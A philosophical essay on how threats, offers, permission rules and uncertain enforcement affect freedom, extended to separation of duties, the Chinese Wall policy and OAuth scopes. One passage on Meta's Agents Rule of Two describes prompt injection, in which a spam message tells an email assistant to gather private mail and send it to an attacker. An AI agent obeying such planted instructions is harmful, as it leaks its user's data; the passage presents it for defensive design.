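Steiner is still partly right that *making* a threat doesn't reduce liberty. If the police had decided to jail pamphleteers but told nobody, PWV, PW and PV would already be closed to the resident, and she would discover this only by publishing. Announcing the decision would inform her of the loss without adding to it. A threat the speaker doesn't intend to carry out closes no options by itself, though it may well control someone who believes it. But as Garnett notes, someone who makes a conditional threat normally makes it true that the harm will follow if the victim refuses. The loss begins when someone becomes ready and able to impose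 the penalty, which is often but not always when he announces it.

The same point helps with threats of death, which are otherwise awkward for Day. According to Panichas, Day requires the inability to be retrievable because he thinks that questions about freedom to perform an act don't arise once someone is permanently unable to perform it. It seems to follow that a mugger who kills his victim does not make him unfree to walk home, since the dead man will never be able to walk again. But while the victim is alive and under threat, he is unable to keep his wallet and then walk home, and the mugger could restore that ability by leaving. Day's definition therefore gives a more sensible result when applied to the threat than when applied to the killing.

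### Removing an option or replacing it

One might object that a threat doesn't reduce the number of options. Before the mugger appeared, the victim could keep his wallet or hand it over, and he can still do either after the threat.

The loss appears once the list includes something he might do later. Suppose he can also choose whether to walk home. Before the threat, he could combine either choice about the wallet with either choice about walking, which gave him four courses of action. Now he can't both keep the wallet and walk home, so three remain. Handing over the wallet would also stop him from spending the money in it, but that was true before the threat, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

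In his own theory of freedom, Pettit says the mugger replaces the victim's option of safely keeping his wallet with the worse option of keeping it and getting stabbed. This explains why the number of options seems unchanged, and it is compatible with the argument about combinations. Suppose the resident's list separated "publish and spend the rest of the day idle at home" from "publish and spend the rest of the day idle in a cell". Only the first would be open without the threat, and only the second with it. The second would replace the first, but three other courses would disappear, so the total would still fall from eight to five.

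The two accounts differ more over penalties that remove few or no options. A rich resident who has to pay a small fine keeps all eight courses of action on the short list, but Pettit can say that the resident has lost the option of publishing without paying and now has to pay to publish. He can say the same of a penalty that hurts without preventing much. His account is closer to people's complaints about threats, which are seldom only that some combination of actions has become impossible.

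But Pettit's account needs a way to tell when a replacement is for the worse, and this raises the difficulty about desires again. A resident who longs for arrest would rather publish and go to jail than publish and stay at home. The account could use most people's preferences instead, so that her unusual wishes wouldn't matter. The judgement would still depend on somebody's preferences, while her inability to work from a cell doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

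### Offers

Offers, like threats, change what happens if a person does one thing rather than another, so a defender of the argument about combinations needs to explain why offers don't close courses too. Suppose the resident can't afford the fare to visit her family. Four courses are open to her: PW, "P only", "W only" and "none". A newspaper owner then offers to pay the fare if she publishes. She can now also complete PWV and PV, which gives her six courses. She keeps the original four because she can publish and turn the money down.

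A person can usually decline a benefit but not a penalty, which explains most of the difference in how the two affect a person's options. A benefit that can't be declined may also remove options. If the newspaper printed the photograph of everyone who published a pamphlet, with or without their consent, many people would be delighted, but nobody could publish a pamphlet and stay unknown.

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, reports that people sometimes distinguish offers from threats in a similar way, by saying that an offer always increases the number of options its recipient *believes* she has, while a threat always decreases it. Her beliefs explain how she responds, but they can differ from the options she actually has. For example, someone falsely promised the bus fare may believe she can take the bus when she can't.

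Steiner distinguished threats from offers by comparing how desirable three things are to the recipient: doing what the proposer wants (*a*), not doing it (*b*), and the normal course of events had there been no proposal (*n*). On his account, a proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n* and a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*. If *a* > *n* > *b*, it is a mixture of the two, which he called a *throffer*, such as a promise of a hundred pounds for doing a job combined with a threat of death for refusing.

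Stevens shows that this misclassifies some simple cases. If someone offers a woman a handful of beans for her cow, she would probably rather keep the cow, so *b* is greater than *a*, but the proposal is still an offer, even if a bad one. Stevens suggests comparing each of her choices with the same choice without the proposal. Parting with the cow for beans is more attractive than parting with it for nothing, and keeping it is as attractive as before, so the proposal is an offer. If the other party also threatens to kill her if she keeps the cow, it is a throffer.

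This is also the right comparison for counting courses, with availability in place of desirability. We ask which courses that include the act would have been open without the proposal, then ask the same about the courses that omit it. The results can differ from those of Stevens's test. For example, a resident who detests her family might be glad of a penalty that kept her from visiting them. The penalty would not make publishing less attractive to her, so it might not count as a threat by his test, but it would still close PV.

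### What would have happened otherwise

The comparison depends on what the recipient could have done if nobody had made the proposal. Stevens discusses Robert Nozick's case of an addict whose usual dealer, who normally charges $20, says that today he will supply the drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. If the addict can easily buy the drugs elsewhere for $20, he has lost no important option and has gained the chance to get them without paying. If he can't, he can no longer get the drugs without hurting anyone.

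By Stevens's criteria, the proposal is an offer if there is another supplier and a throffer if there isn't. Stevens admits to some discomfort about this, because it seems to imply that a monopolist makes a throffer whenever he raises a price, when surely he has just made a less attractive offer. Listing the addict's possible courses of action avoids the argument over what to call the proposal. The list shows that he can now get his drugs without spending $20, but can't get them without committing an assault.

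Kristjánsson distinguishes proposals that say "if" from those that say "if and only if". A parent who tells a child that she will get a sweet if she fetches the newspaper has made an offer, since she may have other ways to get one. If the parent says "if and only if", Kristjánsson thinks the proposal includes a threat, because it puts an obstacle in the way of getting a sweet by any other means. Whether this removes an option depends on the child's circumstances. If she had nowhere else to get a sweet, she loses nothing when the parent adds "only if".

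Ralf Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, describes a more sweeping view of this kind, on which even an ordinary sale is coercive. The shopkeeper threatens to withhold the goods unless the customer pays, and the state backs him by enforcing property rights. Enforcement does make the customer unfree to take a jacket without paying. But she would be just as unfree to do that if the shopkeeper refused to sell it at all, and his offer to sell it adds the option of taking it and paying.

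The starting point for comparison matters most when the agent's situation is already bad. In another of Nozick's cases, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task today. Nozick thought this proposal was an offer compared with what the slave could expect, and a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Stevens replied that it is only an offer, though a coercive one.

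In counting the slave's options, the proposal and the owner's power are separate constraints. The proposal gives him more options, because he can now do the task and then do whatever a beating would have made impossible. The owner's practice of beating him had removed those options, and it still removes them if he refuses. One can therefore say that the proposal made the slave slightly freer than he was the day before without implying that the owner has increased his freedom overall.

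### Acts that nobody could reasonably choose

Many philosophers would rather say simply that the resident is unfree to publish. S. I. Benn and W. L. Weinstein held in 1971 that other people can make someone unfree to do something by making it *ineligible*, meaning that nobody could reasonably expect her to choose it. Miller also allows an act's bad consequences to count as constraints if another person is morally responsible for them. On both accounts, freedom still concerns a single act, but more things count as obstacles to it. Most people think about threats this way before they encounter the argument about combinations.

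White (1970) gave an early version of the approach in *Negative Liberty*. He argued that a person is unfree to do something only if it is impossible for her or "in some measure not eligible", and that threats deprive people of liberty to different degrees. The death penalty for murder significantly deprives a person of the freedom to commit murder, but a fine of a thousand dollars does not, especially if she is wealthy. The same fine for parking in a certain spot would probably be a significant deprivation, because parking there matters so much less.

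On the combination account, a thousand-dollar fine removes much the same options whether it is for murder or for parking. The offender can no longer commit the offence and then spend that thousand dollars on something else. White's comparison is a better guide to whether the fine will deter people, but that depends on how much they want to do the forbidden thing, and Steiner was trying to avoid this dependence on desires.

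Benn and Weinstein's standard of reasonableness partly avoids this problem, since it doesn't vary with each individual's wishes. A resident who would gladly go to jail for her pamphlet could still count as unfree to publish it, because nobody could reasonably expect her to. But if someone offered her a million dollars to keep quiet, it might be just as unreasonable to expect her to publish, yet few people would say she had become unfree to do so. A defender of ineligibility could exclude offers by stipulation, or because they leave publishing as attractive as before. On either answer, a person isn't unfree to perform an act merely because it would be unreasonable to choose it.

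On the other side, Day, Carter and Kramer must say, oddly, that someone who faces twenty years in prison for publishing is free to publish. They can add that if she publishes, she will be unable to do many other things afterwards, and this may be all people mean when they call her unfree. Some readers will still think that an account of freedom should allow us to say that a censor makes people unfree to publish.

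In *Liberty, Threats and Ineligibility*, Bader objects that existing accounts rely on an empirical notion of ineligibility, and he substitutes a normative one. In terms of MacCallum's formula, he doesn't change what counts as a constraint (*y*), which still has to make something impossible. He accounts for threats through *z*, what the agent is or isn't free to do. The argument about combinations also puts the loss in *z*, but identifies it by what the agent can physically do.

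His *Liberty and justice* describes a "moralised" conception of liberty, which uses norms to limit *z*. On this conception, a person can be free or unfree to do only what she has a right to do, and others make her unfree only if they violate her rights by stopping her. A policeman who prevents a theft therefore takes away none of the thief's liberty, while one who wrongly prevents the resident from publishing takes away some of hers. This matches the common feeling that a mugger and a just law affect people differently, even when both rely on threats.

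But a moralised conception is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a law reduces freedom before deciding whether it is just. Bader accepts that moralised freedom can't play a fundamental role in justifying a theory of justice, since we have to know people's rights before we can say what they are free to do. A count of the courses of action open to someone can be the same whether the threat comes from a policeman or a mugger. Anyone who thinks the policeman is justified can then say that he has reduced someone's freedom for a good reason.

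### Judging a proposal by its total effect

Ian Hunt agrees with Carter that overall freedom matters and is more than a list of specific freedoms, but he disagrees about how to measure it. For Hunt, freedom is a capacity to pursue one's interests, and one can tell whether something is a constraint only from its effect on that capacity as a whole. He holds that a proposal is coercive if it reduces the recipient's overall freedom in a way that society could correct. Finding out whether it does requires weighing the options it opens against those it closes, and Hunt thinks this requires moral judgements about the circumstances of the proposal.

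In Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a woman's child, on condition that she becomes his mistress. Feinberg thought the offer was coercive even though it gave her more options and so more freedom. Hunt replies that the millionaire lets her save the child only if she gives up the option of not being his mistress. She gains as a parent, but she may lose some of her capacity to pursue her sexual interests, so it isn't obvious that she is freer overall.

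Counting the courses of action open to the mother supports Feinberg on this point. Before the offer, she could not save her child. She can still refuse the millionaire, with the same result as before, and she can now accept. She cannot save the child without becoming his mistress, but she could not do that before the offer either. The conclusion changes if he would otherwise have paid for the treatment, because then his condition has closed a course that was open to her. Hunt could also say that the millionaire ought to pay without conditions, and that one should compare the offer with what he ought to do. That choice of starting point would depend on a moral judgement.

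Hunt's view is more persuasive when a proposal closes some options as well as opening others. Suppose the newspaper owner, having offered the resident the fare if she publishes, adds that his men will lock her up until midnight if she doesn't. She started with PW, "P only", "W only" and "none". She has gained PWV and PV and lost "W only", so her total has risen from four to five, even though she is now threatened with imprisonment. The offer alone would have raised the total to six, so the threat still made her less free than she would have been with only the offer. But to say that the whole proposal has made her freer, one has to assume that the two evenings with her family count for at least as much as the quiet day at work that she can no longer choose. Carter hoped to settle such weights by physical extent, without asking what the options are worth to anyone, but Hunt thinks this is impossible.

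## Permission rules that allow each act but not the combination

A threat limits what a person can combine by attaching a harm to one of the acts. A *permission rule*, which states which acts or combinations of acts an agent may perform, can limit combinations directly. Suppose the resident's family lives across a bridge. The town council lets people publish pamphlets and cross the bridge, but not both on the same day, so she may not publish on a day when she visits her family.

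The council can consistently permit publishing and permit visiting while forbidding the combination. A set of rules permits an act if at least one course of action that includes the act complies with all the rules. PW complies and includes publishing, and WV complies and includes visiting, but no compliant course includes both. Permission is like ability in this respect. The council's rule forbids two of the resident's eight courses, PWV and PV, whereas a ban on publishing would forbid four.

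Everyday permissions often leave it unclear whether the combination is allowed. A waiter who says that lunch comes with soup or salad means that the customer may have one but not both. A parent who tells a child that she may watch television or play outside this afternoon probably wouldn't mind if she did both. Both sentences use "or", and only the circumstances show whether the speaker would allow the combination.

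### What a rule forbids and what it prevents

In Kramer's terms, the council's rule reduces the resident's deontic freedom, which concerns what she may do. It reduces her physical freedom only if somebody enforces it. If nobody does, she can still publish and then cross the bridge, so all eight courses are open to her, although she may take only six. If a guard at the bridge has a list of the day's publishers and turns them back, she can no longer complete PWV or PV, and she is unfree to do so because other people prevent her.

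| Situation | Courses she may take | Courses open to her |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that nobody enforces | 6 | 8 |
| The rule, and a guard who turns back publishers | 6 | 6 |
| The rule, and a guard who turns everyone back | 6 | 4 |
| No rule, and a gang that turns back publishers | 8 | 6 |

A guard without a list can't tell who has published. If he turns everyone back, he also closes WV and "V only", which the council permits. If the council fined offenders instead of posting a guard, it would close whatever the fine later stopped them from doing, as with the bus fare.

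Rules, unlike physical obstacles, can also require acts. Even if people can always refrain from an act, as Kramer holds, the law can forbid them to refrain. A taxpayer is physically able to leave her tax form unsigned, for example, but she is not permitted to. Rules can therefore leave someone with no permitted course. If the council required everyone to work in the afternoon and visit relatives in the evening, and also forbade doing both on one day, the resident would break a rule whatever she did, even though eight courses would still be physically open to her. Nobody would write such rules deliberately, but officials might produce them by writing each rule separately.

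Anyone counting permitted courses of action has to specify which rules the count covers. Kramer includes legal mandates, moral principles and institutional rules, which can conflict. The resident's pamphlet might be legal and still break her employer's rules.

### Money as a permission rule

In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen compares money to a permission of this kind. He was arguing against Berlin and Rawls, who held that poverty doesn't reduce people's liberty but only makes it less useful to them. For Berlin, a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use that freedom. Cohen would say that this man, like the shopper who can't pay for a jacket, is unfree because other people will stop him if he tries to take the room, and Berlin himself counts such interference as a loss of freedom. Cohen also imagines an airline stopping two people from boarding a plane,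 one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. The airline blocks both in the same way, so it would be strange to say that only the first was unfree to board.

Cohen then imagines a society without money in which the state owns everything and gives people tickets for what they may do. A simple ticket might allow its holder to plough a certain field. A more complex one sets out "a disjunction of conjunctions of courses of action", which means the holder may choose one of several listed combinations, such as A, B, C and D, or B, C, D and E. Armed force stops her if she tries anything her tickets don't allow. Cohen holds that a sum of money is "tantamount to" a licence of this form, though not identical to one.

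Suppose a shopper has 10 units of money and a shop sells three goods priced at 4, 5 and 6. She can afford any one of them. Of the eight possible baskets, counting the empty one, she can afford six: the empty basket, each good alone, and the pairs priced 4 and 5 or 4 and 6. With 8 units, she could still afford any single good but no two together, which would leave her four baskets. As her money rises from 6 units to 15, the number of baskets she can afford doubles from four to eight, even though she can afford each single good throughout.

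Thirty goods would make more than a billion baskets to check. Cohen remarks that only our limited knowledge and intelligence prevent us from looking at a five-pound note and seeing which combinations of actions it frees us to perform.

Cohen admits that the comparison between money and tickets is inexact. In the first version of his imaginary society, a ticket guarantees access and nobody gets access without one. Money doesn't guarantee access and isn't always needed for it, because the owner of a sweater can refuse to sell it or can give it away. Cohen responds by giving officials in the story a little discretion to turn away people with tickets and admit people without them. Tickets would still largely determine what people were free to do. This reply is convincing for shops, which rarely refuse a customer's money, but less so for housing, where a landlord may be able to choose among several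 applicants who can all pay the rent.

Cohen also assumes full enforcement, meaning other people stop a person from doing something when and only when it is illegal. This assumption lets him infer what people are free to do from what they may legally do. In an unguarded shop, someone with no money could walk out with any of the eight baskets, though she may legally take only the empty one.

Similar limits can apply to several people at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cohen's argument that any one worker may be free to escape the working class by setting up a business, but there is room for only a few to do so. Each worker's freedom to leave depends on most of the others staying, so they are unfree to leave together.

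Money has a practical advantage over most permission rules because the amount a person has left already reflects what she has spent. A shopper who spends 4 of her 10 units has 6 left, and can buy either of the remaining goods but not both. The shopkeeper doesn't need to know what she bought earlier, whereas the guard at the bridge needs a list to keep track of earlier acts.

### Separation of duties

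Software can enforce a permission rule by refusing any request that breaks it, so that users can do only what they are permitted to do. In practice, what users can do often differs from what they are permitted to do. OpenAI warns security teams in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an AI agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

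*Separation of duties* is a rule about combinations that accountants used long before computers. One person may create a payment or approve it, but not both, because someone who could do both might invent an invoice and pay herself. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* list it as a control activity for federal agencies, under the name "segregation of duties". But the term has no single accepted meaning, according to Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), and different versions leave people with quite different options.

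A clerk deals with two payments and has a colleague ready to do whatever she leaves undone. Without a rule, she can create each payment, approve it, do both, or do neither, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

| Rule | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| No separation of duties | 16 |
| She may not create and approve the same payment | 9 |
| She may not create any payment and approve any payment | 7 |
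| Her manager has made her a creator, so she may never approve | 4 |

The table's first separation-of-duties rule leaves her three options for each payment: create it, approve it, or do neither. The next rule lets her be a creator or an approver, but she must keep the same role for both payments. Under either rule, she could begin by creating or approving any payment. A fixed role removes that choice, but it is much easier to enforce because an administrator can withhold one of the two permissions before she starts work.

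A rule that nobody may hold both permissions at once can still let one person perform both steps. Suppose the clerk creates a payment on Monday and moves to the approvals desk on Tuesday, while the payment is still awaiting approval. She can approve it, although she held only one permission on each day. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr identify a related weakness in role-based access control, a widely used method that attaches permissions to jobs and assigns people to those jobs. The standard form can't express a rule against one person performing both steps on the same item, so they propose adding a history of what each person has done.

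### The Chinese Wall

A market analyst may advise a bank and an oil company, but she shouldn't advise two competing oil companies, because she would know the secrets of both. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this practice into a formal rule for computer systems. They put each company's confidential files into a dataset and grouped the datasets of competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". A new analyst may open any dataset, but after that she may open another only if she has opened nothing else in its class. She can therefore open Bank A's dataset and either oil company's, but once she opens one oil company's dataset, she loses access to the other's.

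Suppose there are two oil companies and three banks, with one confidential file on each. Without the rule, an analyst could read any of 2⁵ = 32 sets of files by the end of the year, including the empty set. Under the rule, she has three options for the oil companies (neither, A or B) and four for the banks (none, or one of the three), which makes 3 × 4 = 12 sets. The rule removes 20 of the 32 sets, even though she may still open any of the five files first.

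Brewer and Nash compared their policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military model in which access depends on matching labels on users to labels on files. In a system with three classes of three companies, they counted 27 ways to assign an analyst one company from each class. Any of these assignments would prevent conflicts of interest, but someone else would choose the companies for her. In the smaller example, an analyst assigned Oil Company A and Bank A could read only four sets of files, while an analyst with access to everything could read all 32. Brewer and Nash concluded that the military model could represent either the analyst's free choice or the limit on it, but not both.

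To have both, the computer needs a record of who has opened what. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) describe the general requirement as changing people's rights dynamically to prevent unauthorised actions. The record also matters when staff change. If an analyst falls ill and her manager wants a colleague to take over one of her companies, the manager has to know whether the colleague has ever read a competitor's file. The manager can't find this out from a list of the colleague's current permissions.

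One analyst's choices can also affect what the firm can do. The firm needs at least three analysts to cover three competing banks. If all three choose Oil Company A, nobody may then read the file on Oil Company B.

Two analysts can also defeat the rule without either opening a forbidden file. One reads the file on Oil Company A and copies it into Bank A's file. A colleague who advises Oil Company B also has access to Bank A's file and finds the copy there. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing as well. An analyst may write to a company's file only if she has no access to another company's confidential data. An analyst who has opened two companies' files can write to neither, although she could have written to either if she had opened only that file.

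### Permission scopes in software

OAuth is a standard that lets an app act for a user in another service without having her password. The app asks for one or more *scopes*, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as reading a calendar or sending mail. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token that the app presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) specifies that scopes are listed with spaces between them. Each service defines its own labels, their order doesn't matter, and each one "adds an additional access range".

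A plain list of scopes can't express "either but not both", because every label adds access. A service with one label for creating payments and another for approving them could grant an app neither, either or both, but an app with both labels could do both. More generally, a list of *k* independent labels permits all 2ᵏ combinations of the corresponding acts. Two labels permit four combinations, but separation of duties allows only three for a single payment, because it rules out doing both. No list of labels for the analyst's five files would permit exactly her twelve sets.

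Hardt himself had objected to the wording about adding access while the working group was drafting the standard, but the wording stayed. He wrote to the group's mailing list in 2010 that a service might want some labels to restrict others, so that READ next to PHOTOS would limit what the app could do with the photos. Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *semantics of scope parameter*, replied that general-purpose software had to be able to rely on "x y" including both x and y, even if it didn't know what either label meant. A service that wanted a different structure could put it inside one long label without spaces.

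His suggestion lets a service name an exclusive permission with a single label, such as "create-or-approve". But whenever the app tried to approve a payment, the service would still have to check whether that app had created it.

A later extension has much the same limitation. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, is meant to let apps request permissions as narrow as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. An entry that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every action for every kind, so asking to read and write contacts and photos produces four permissions. With two entries, an app can ask only to read contacts and to write photos, but it may still do both, because separate entries add up. Services can define their own fields, perhaps including one for "at most one of these", but they would have to work out how to enforce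 it.

A service can sometimes enforce "either but not both" without a record of the past. If an app requests both acts at once, the service can refuse the request. It can also grant only one of two scopes, because Hardt's standard lets services give an app less than it asked for. But the app may request the other scope the next day, and the service then needs a record of what it granted before or what the app has done since. When two acts happen at different times, information about the first has to be available at the second. It can come from a log, the creator's name on a payment, or the balance in a shopper's purse.

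Some rules for AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out tasks with other software, also limit combinations. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Seven of the eight combinations are therefore acceptable, and an agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule is a response to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a spam message might instruct an email assistant to collect its user's private mail and send it to the attacker, which would require all three properties. Meta also allows some agents to switch between permitted combinations during a session,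 for instance by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. If the agent regained that ability later in the session, an instruction from the web could cause it to send out the internal data it had read. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles and notes that it can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

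### Auditing a permission rule

An auditor can begin checking what a permission rule allows by testing each act separately, resetting the system before each test. If she opens Oil Company A's file and then tries Oil Company B's without clearing the record, the computer will refuse, and she may wrongly report that new analysts can't read B's file. With the resets, she finds that a new analyst can open any one of the five files, just as the shopper with 10 units can buy any one of the three goods.

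She should then try every pair of acts, in both orders. The five files form ten pairs, and four fail: the pair of oil companies and the three pairs of banks. She can work out all twelve permitted sets from these results because every forbidden set contains a forbidden pair. Other rules require testing larger combinations. A shopper with 12 units can buy any two of the three goods but not all three, and an agent under Meta's rule may likewise have only two of the three properties. If a rule sets a budget or a maximum number, the auditor has to try combinations large enough to exceed it.

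Testing longer sequences shows whether the system loses its record of earlier acts. Between acts, the auditor should try anything that might clear that record, such as starting a new session, waiting until midnight, requesting another token or moving the clerk to a different desk. She should also have two users act in turn, as the analysts did when one copied a file for the other to find. She can't try everything, since even five acts, each performed at most once, give 325 possible sequences, but she can start with those that would do the most harm if they succeeded.

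Comparing the written permissions cannot replace these tests. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to tell which of two arbitrary detailed requests would grant more access, because each service decides what its fields mean.

For each test, the auditor should record whether the rule permits the sequence and whether the system let her complete it. If she completes a forbidden sequence, the rule has not prevented that course of action, even if a penalty might follow. If a permitted sequence fails, the system is preventing more than the rule forbids, as the guard did when he had no list and turned everyone back.

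## Allowing for uncertain enforcement

The police don't catch everyone who breaks a rule. Suppose that if the resident publishes, they will jail her until midnight with probability *q*. Five of her eight courses are open whatever the police do, and PWV, PW and PV are each open with probability 1 − *q*. Her expected number of courses, which weights each course by its chance of being open, is therefore 5 + 3(1 − *q*). If the police jail one publisher in five, *q* is 0.2 and the expected number is 7.4.

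She has either eight courses, if the police would leave her alone, or five, if they wouldn't, because the three uncertain courses are all open or all closed. The expected number doesn't show this. In another town, nobody goes to jail for publishing, but the factory has a 20% chance of turning publishers away, and the bus driver has an independent 20% chance of refusing to carry them to their families. PW and PV are then each open with a probability of 0.8, and PWV, which requires both the factory and the driver to accept her, with a probability of 0.64. The expected number of courses is 7.24, slightly lower than under the threat of jail. Yet she has a 96% chance of being able to publish and then do at least one of the other two things, compared with 80% under the threat of jail. Anyone who cares about conjunctive freedoms should therefore note which courses depend on the same event.

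Carter and Shnayderman leave open whether probabilities determine how free someone is to do a particular thing or affect only her overall freedom. On the first view, the resident is free to publish and visit to a degree of 0.8. On the second, she is either free to do both or not, and there is an 80% chance that she is. Her total is 7.4 on either view, so someone who believes that specific freedom has no degrees can still accept the sum.

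Schmidt's condition for being free to act is a high enough probability of success if one tries, which suggests using a cut-off instead. With a cut-off of three chances in four, the resident would have all eight courses when *q* was 0.2 but only five when it was 0.3. A cut-off suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether she is free to publish and then visit her family. It is less suitable for totals, because a slight change in policing could remove three courses at once, while a much larger change that did not cross the cut-off would remove none. The expected number changes gradually and approaches eight as *q* approaches zero, although some philosophers deny that improbable interference by a powerful person matters so little.

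### The chance of being stopped if she tries

The probability *q* is the chance of jail *if the resident publishes*, which can be very different from the chance that she is in jail on a given day. Suppose the police jail every publisher, and she publishes one day in ten, so she spends one afternoon in ten in a cell. Someone who set *q* to 0.1 would conclude that she had 7.7 courses, but she has only five, since she loses her afternoon and evening every time she publishes.

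| How often she publishes | Total using her daily chance of jail | Total using the chance of jail if she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5 | 5 |
| One day in two | 6.5 | 5 |
| One day in ten | 7.7 | 5 |
| Never | 8 | 5 |

The first total rises as she becomes more obedient, so a resident too frightened ever to publish would seem as free as one whom nobody threatened. This is the problem of the contented slave again, with fear in place of contentment. Probabilities conditional on her making the attempt avoid this result.

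Official statistics can easily lead to the same mistake. The number of arrests per resident depends on how many people publish as well as how the police treat them. Arrests per pamphlet are more useful, but they can also mislead. If people publish only on mornings when the police are busy guarding a visiting minister, the records may show no arrests, even though anyone who published on an ordinary morning would go to jail. The relevant figure is the chance that this resident would be jailed if they published on the day in question.

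Sometimes nobody knows that figure. Kramer faced a similar problem when deciding which consequences of an act to include in measuring freedom. He proposed discounting each consequence by its probability and including only those whose probabilities we can assign with confidence. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, objected that our ignorance may limit our estimates of someone's freedom, but gives no reason to think that it limits the freedom itself. His point also applies to policing. If *q* might be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the resident's total lies between 7.7 and 6.5, and reporting that range is better than leaving the threat out.

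Accounts differ on which probability Carter had in mind. Cote attributes the unconditional version to him, citing page 191 of *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). On this reading, Carter discounts each option by the overall probability that somebody will make it unavailable, whether or not the agent intends to take it. Carter and Shnayderman state the conditional version, citing pages 233 to 245 of the same book. For each action or set of actions, they ask how probable interference would be if the agent attempted it. Cote recognises that Carter, Kramer and Steiner all call a person unfree to do something if others would stop her when she tried, but he objects that their measures don't reflect this. The objection applies at most to Carter's 1999 statement of his measure, because Carter and Shnayderman's 2018 article explicitly uses the conditional version. The case against Kramer is weaker, since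 Cote concedes that Kramer never states how to interpret the probabilities, and Cote only assumes that Kramer agrees with Carter.

Cote has a good example against the unconditional view, whoever held it. He imagines a sworn enemy who can read his mind and tries to prevent whatever he intends to do. Suppose such an enemy blocks the resident's plan for the day nine times in ten, unless she plans to do nothing. If she is equally likely to plan any of her eight courses, each of the seven besides doing nothing has only about an 11% chance of being blocked on a given day, so the unconditional total is 7.2. But whichever of the seven she chooses, she has just one chance in ten of completing it. The conditional total is 7 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.7, so she is less free than someone with only two courses, both certain.

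### Options that are more or less accessible

Cote (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, proposed building such probabilities into the option set. The set becomes a *fuzzy set*, in which each option has a membership grade between 0 and 1 instead of simply belonging or not belonging. Cote defines the grade as the chance that the agent would succeed in choosing the option if she intended to. An option with a grade of 1 is fully accessible, one with a grade of 0 is unavailable, and one with a grade in between is partially accessible. The size of the set is the sum of the grades.

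When *q* is 0.2, five of the resident's courses have a grade of 1 and three have a grade of 0.8, for a total of 7.4 again. So for uncertain penalties, the proposal gives the same total as calculating the expected number of courses, as long as the probabilities are conditional. But Cote allows grades to depend on anything that affects the agent's success, including what she knows and how well she resists temptation.

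The effect of knowledge is clearest in an example that Cote takes from Garnett. A prisoner is in a cell whose door has a combination lock. Nothing prevents him from keying in 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, which is the right combination, but he doesn't know that it is. Garnett used the case against Carter, who counts a movement once however many descriptions it has, so that keying in those numbers is the same movement as opening the lock. Carter therefore seems to have to say either that the prisoner is free to open the lock, so his captors have failed to confine him, or that he isn't free to press keys that nobody stops him from pressing. Garnett concluded that ignorance itself limits liberty.

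On Cote's account, leaving the room is available to the prisoner but barely accessible. Seven digits have ten million combinations, so if he has time for only one guess, the grade of accessibility is one in ten million. Learning the first five digits would raise it to one in a hundred, making him freer even though the door had not changed.

This description of the case is attractive, but it makes options harder to list. A prisoner who intends to key in 7-3-5-1-9-2-8 will succeed, while one who intends to open the lock will almost certainly fail, even though success would involve the same movement in both cases. The grade therefore depends on how we describe what he intends. We have to choose a description, such as "leave the room", before we can assign a probability, and we can't follow Carter in treating all descriptions of a movement as interchangeable.

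Cote's main example concerns willpower. Every night for a week, Willy and Regina can complete job applications, solve logic problems, work on their essays or go out drinking with friends. Both would love to go out, but they have urgent deadlines and have resolved to work. Regina nearly always keeps her resolutions, while Willy is easily tempted and rarely does. A plain count gives each of them four options. If all of Regina's options have a grade of 1, her total is 4. Willy's option of going out also has a grade of 1, since he has no trouble doing it. If he has only a 30% chance of carrying out an intention to do each of the three kinds of work, his total is 1.9.

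If Willy's friends left town, he would lose the option of drinking with them, but he might have no further trouble working. His total would then rise from 1.9 to 3. Cote accepts that losing a tempting option can make someone freer in this way, which would be impossible if we simply counted options. But if Willy had started with an 80% chance of doing each kind of work, his total would have fallen from 3.4 to 3.

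The grades don't measure effort. Someone who struggles against temptation every night but always wins has fully accessible options, so temptation makes her life harder without making her less free. Cote uses this point against the suggestion that weak will merely makes Willy's options worse. Someone who values struggle might prefer Willy's options to Regina's, but Willy would still be less able to count on doing what he had decided.

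*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on the article, points out that the grades have to be specific to each person, since Willy and Regina have the same four options. It also suggests that the focus on willpower makes the idea seem narrower than it is. Two people may be able to reach the same options although one is poorer and has to work much longer to do so, and grades could record the difference in their chances. A less comfortable consequence, also noted in the commentary, is that one certain option can outweigh several uncertain ones, because only the sum of the grades matters. A person with a single sure course, and therefore no choice, scores 1, while a person with four courses that each have a 20% chance of success scores 0.8.

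### Whether a weak will is a constraint

Carter had rejected a similar idea, which was to score each option from 0 to 1 by how far the agent's own desires stood in the way. He argued that we can tell which desires are constraints only by judging the value of the purposes they hinder. Cote replies that his grades refer only to intentions and the chances of carrying them out. A workaholic who intends to take a holiday but can't stay away from the office has a low grade for the holiday, whether or not it would be good for him.

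That answers the charge that the measure depends on values, but a negative theorist may still object that nobody has done anything to Willy. Cote points to cases where somebody has done something, such as waving a bag of cocaine in front of an addict who is trying to stay clean. A negative theorist could accept this and count only the part of the loss that other people cause. Cote would go further, since he thinks people are free to do something if and only if they can do it.

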